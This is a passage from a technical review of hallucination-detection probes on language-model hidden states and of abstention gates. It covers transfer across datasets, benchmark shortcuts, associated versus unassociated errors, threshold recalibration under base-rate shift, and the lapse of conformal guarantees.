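| Bhandari and colleagues, TriviaQA to PopQA | 0.69–0.76 | 0.57–0.68 |
| *TriLens*, one benchmark to another | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, RAGTruth to HaluEval, questions | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, RAGTruth to HaluEval, summaries | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |

Probes transfer best between sets of short factual questions and worst between tasks with different forms of answer. But this doesn't explain every result. SQuAD and part of RAGTruth both contain questions about a passage, yet probes failed to transfer between them, and probes trained on summaries transferred poorly to other summaries.

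### Why the studies disagree

The amount of training data probably explains part of the disagreement. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods and found that none did reliably better than chance on RAGTruth, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 there. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth replies, 400 of them for training, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. Even with that many, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe nearly memorized the training replies until they limited its capacity. Limiting it raised the AUROC on test replies by 0.03 to 0.10.

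Training on more varied data may help too, but the evidence is mixed. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* trained probes on two datasets, and they still failed on the third. Cho and colleagues report that training on several datasets raised AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. These scores are evidence of transfer only for test datasets that were left out of training.

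The studies also define errors differently. In RAGTruth, a true statement counts as an error if the document doesn't support it, while in TriviaQA an answer only has to match the known one. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on at least 100,000 question-answer pairs, labeled for correctness and shown without documents. On RAGTruth, these probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72, far below probes trained on about 15,000 replies labeled for whether the document supported them. The two sets of probes differed in other ways, but a clear gap remained after the researchers removed the largest of these differences.

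### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

A probe can do well on a benchmark without detecting errors. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of its replies when turning structured data into text, compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every structured-data reply and nothing else. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73. When each task was scored separately, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

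A linear probe can easily learn this rule, because the structured-data prompts are in JSON. Dubanowska and colleagues found that the format can be identified perfectly from hidden states. A detector that relies on the format will fail on any dataset where it doesn't indicate errors. The researchers recommend comparing every new detector with such simple rules and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning.

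Other benchmarks include the answer in the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets, as they set them up, put both the correct and the false answer there. On HaluEval, a score that compared only the wording of the answers and used no hidden states had an AUROC of 0.98. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models only the HaluEval questions and grading the answers the models wrote.

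They also tried to remove shortcuts from the training labels. In an ordinary training set, long answers may be wrong more often, so a probe can learn to flag length. They therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the label is

z = c after "True", and z = 1 − c after "False".

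Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each added word, so neither the word nor the length of the answer predicts z by itself.

The training data came from 20,000 TriviaQA questions, with up to 32 different answers to each from three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on new data. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts that work only there.

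The new probes may still use shortcuts. If long answers are usually wrong, a long answer followed by "False" usually has the label 1, so a probe can exploit length by combining the two features. The probes were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain some of the gain.

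The probes that transferred would still make weak gates. At the AUROCs they reached on new data, a gate that withholds 10% of right answers would catch only about 15% to 36% of wrong ones, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. Some PopQA scores may understate the probes' performance, because the models often asked for clarification about ambiguous names and the grading counted this as an error.

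### Unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on new data, either the probe learned the wrong pattern or the hidden states no longer contain the information. Researchers can find out which by training a new probe on the new data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using true and false statements whose surface form they had changed by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging the word order, or translating the statements into French and Spanish.

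Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability, measured how unfamiliar the new wording was. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose, even though each probe was trained on the altered text. In multiple-choice exams, the AUROC fell about as fast on questions the model could answer as on the full set. Greater size didn't reduce the loss. Among the models compared, Llama 3.1 70B lost accuracy fastest, while Gemma 3 4B lost very little.

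Negation was an exception. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, but Haller and colleagues found that new probes trained on negated statements worked well. The information was still in the model, but the old probes had learned the wrong pattern.

These results apply only indirectly to abstention, because the models read statements written by others, whereas a gate has to judge the model's own answers. A model that misreads a garbled question may also answer it worse, and a probe might detect that. The alterations were also mostly artificial. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

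### Errors built on real associations

Even within one dataset, hidden states reveal some errors much better than others. If a model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is wrong, but the answer is based on a real connection, because he lived there and many texts mention the two together. If it answers that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the city may have nothing to do with her. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one.

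To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They labeled the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

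The model produces correct answers and associated errors in much the same way. In both, the middle layers carry a lot of information from the name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts its answer. The hidden states there differ widely between sentences, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 by layer 25. For unassociated errors, less information reaches the end of the sentence and the hidden states stay more alike, with a similarity of about 0.5, so they form a separate cluster.

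Some of this resemblance is due to the labeling, because it selects associated errors for their dependence on the name. But Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which they had not used for labeling.

They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| What supplies the score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
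|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Wikipedia page views alone detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Most of a probe's success on these errors could therefore come from recognizing obscure names. Page views and answer probability are useless for detecting associated errors, and even the best probe detects them poorly.

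Fine-tuning has the same limitation. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which is no higher than the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training it to refuse associated errors instead did little better. It then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

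A probe's AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a probe ranks unassociated errors above correct answers 93% of the time and associated errors above them 69% of the time. Its overall AUROC is 0.91 if 10% of errors are associated and 0.79 if 60% are. About 1% of Llama's errors on the least-viewed subjects were associated, compared with 29% on the most-viewed. So a developer who tests a gate on obscure trivia may overestimate how well it will work on questions about famous people.

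Every method that reads these states faces the same difficulty. A gate will let most associated errors through, a steering vector that a probe switches on will usually stay off, and CASAL will tend to push the hidden state toward answering. Better training labels aren't enough, because Cheang and colleagues labeled the errors correctly and the model still couldn't learn to refuse them. Many of the confident errors that Sadeghi and Becker could hardly change by steering are probably associated errors, since models give those with high probability.

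The best probe finds some information about associated errors, and larger models might contain more. Cheang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models on short factual completions. They recommend checking answers against outside sources. For example, a document stating that Obama was born in Honolulu provides evidence that may be missing from the model's hidden states.

### When errors become rare

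Rathmayr and colleagues' test shows that a threshold can fail while the ranking remains useful. With a threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.76 on RAGTruth, where 35% of the replies contained unsupported statements. On replies from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which contained such statements, F1 fell to 0.40. The AUROCs for these two models were still 0.81 and 0.82, compared with 0.89 for all replies together.

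The lower error rate alone could explain most of this drop. If a probe catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 15% of good ones, its F1 is 0.77 when 35% of replies are bad and 0.51 when 10% are. The somewhat weaker ranking on these two models may explain the rest.

If nothing but the error rate changes, a developer can correct the scores:

new odds of an error = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

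Suppose the probe's scores are accurate probabilities of error on data where one answer in three is wrong, so the base odds of error are 1:2. If only one answer in ten is wrong when the model is in use, the base odds are 1:9, and the odds for each score are multiplied by 2/9. A score of 0.5 then means an 18% chance of error instead of 50%. To withhold only answers that are more likely wrong than right, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.82.

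This correction requires the new error rate, which the developer usually has to estimate by grading some answers, though a few can be enough. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), probes judge whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven tests, the model had seen enough in only 13% to 29% of cases, and the old threshold was 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Resetting the threshold with eight labeled videos closed 93% of that gap. In five other tests, the model had seen enough as often as in training, and resetting the threshold with eight labels lowered accuracy.

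Accuracy can also make this repair look better than it is. In the seven tests, always predicting "not enough" came within three percentage points of the best threshold's accuracy. A developer should therefore also check how many good answers the new threshold lets through.

Unlabeled questions can help if a change has shifted all of the probe's scores by the same amount. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that further training mostly had this effect in vision-language models. The probes still ranked answers well, and re-centering the scores on unlabeled inputs restored them. The paper also proves that no such correction can work for every update. If the average score rises, the model may be making more errors or the scale may have moved, and the scores alone can't show which.

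### Why guarantees lapse

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) described the problem early, using a BERT model trained on SQuAD. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% on five other datasets. Its confidence was lower on the new questions, but not by enough to reflect its lower accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, its answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.

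A conformal guarantee depends on the link between score and error rate staying the same. A developer who grades SQuAD answers with a confidence of 0.6 will find that about 20% are wrong. If half of the answers at that confidence later come from other datasets, 37.5% will be wrong. Grading more SQuAD answers would make the 20% estimate more precise, but no closer to 37.5%.

A gate increases the risk if it withholds a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones (*Conformal Thinking*, 2026). This can happen when the probe's AUROC on new data is below 0.5, as it was for some of Cho and colleagues' probes.

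Kamath and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a separate classifier, the calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset it had not seen. With 80% of the given answers correct, coverage was:

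| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2% |
| BERT's own confidence, after training BERT on the other dataset too | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% |

The other dataset added only 2.4 percentage points to the calibrator's existing gain. It helped more when it resembled the unseen dataset. None of the datasets helped much with HotpotQA.

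A threshold with a formal guarantee can also fail by withholding too many answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated on MMLU let one model answer 28.8% of the science questions in ARC, compared with 69.5% after calibration on ARC. Two other models answered no ARC questions when calibrated on MMLU, and none of the thresholds calibrated on Natural Questions released any answers on TriviaQA.

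Calibrating on the new data restores the guarantee if there are enough graded answers. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong, a developer needs at least 29 graded answers with no errors. The same study found that fewer than 50 examples were not enough in practice.

Some methods show when they can't meet a target. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested probes that predict when a robot will fail. One conformal method always returned a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Learn-then-Test returned no threshold when the calibration data could not support one. It met its target on new tasks far more often, but had no formal guarantee there.

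Other methods try to adapt to the change:

- *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of known groups of questions. When the researchers used it to detect hallucinations, both it and the standard method came close to the target recall on average, but its results varied less.
- *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) keeps updating the system from feedback during use. The researchers tested it on streams of 30,000 questions that switched between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, once or repeatedly. It depends on a steady supply of feedback, which many services don't have.

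A guarantee can stop holding even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing a model's numerical precision or sampling temperature altered the scores enough to make calibrated systems look more reliable than they were. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their observer at a different precision, which lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A developer who compresses a model therefore has to retest the probe and recalibrate the threshold.
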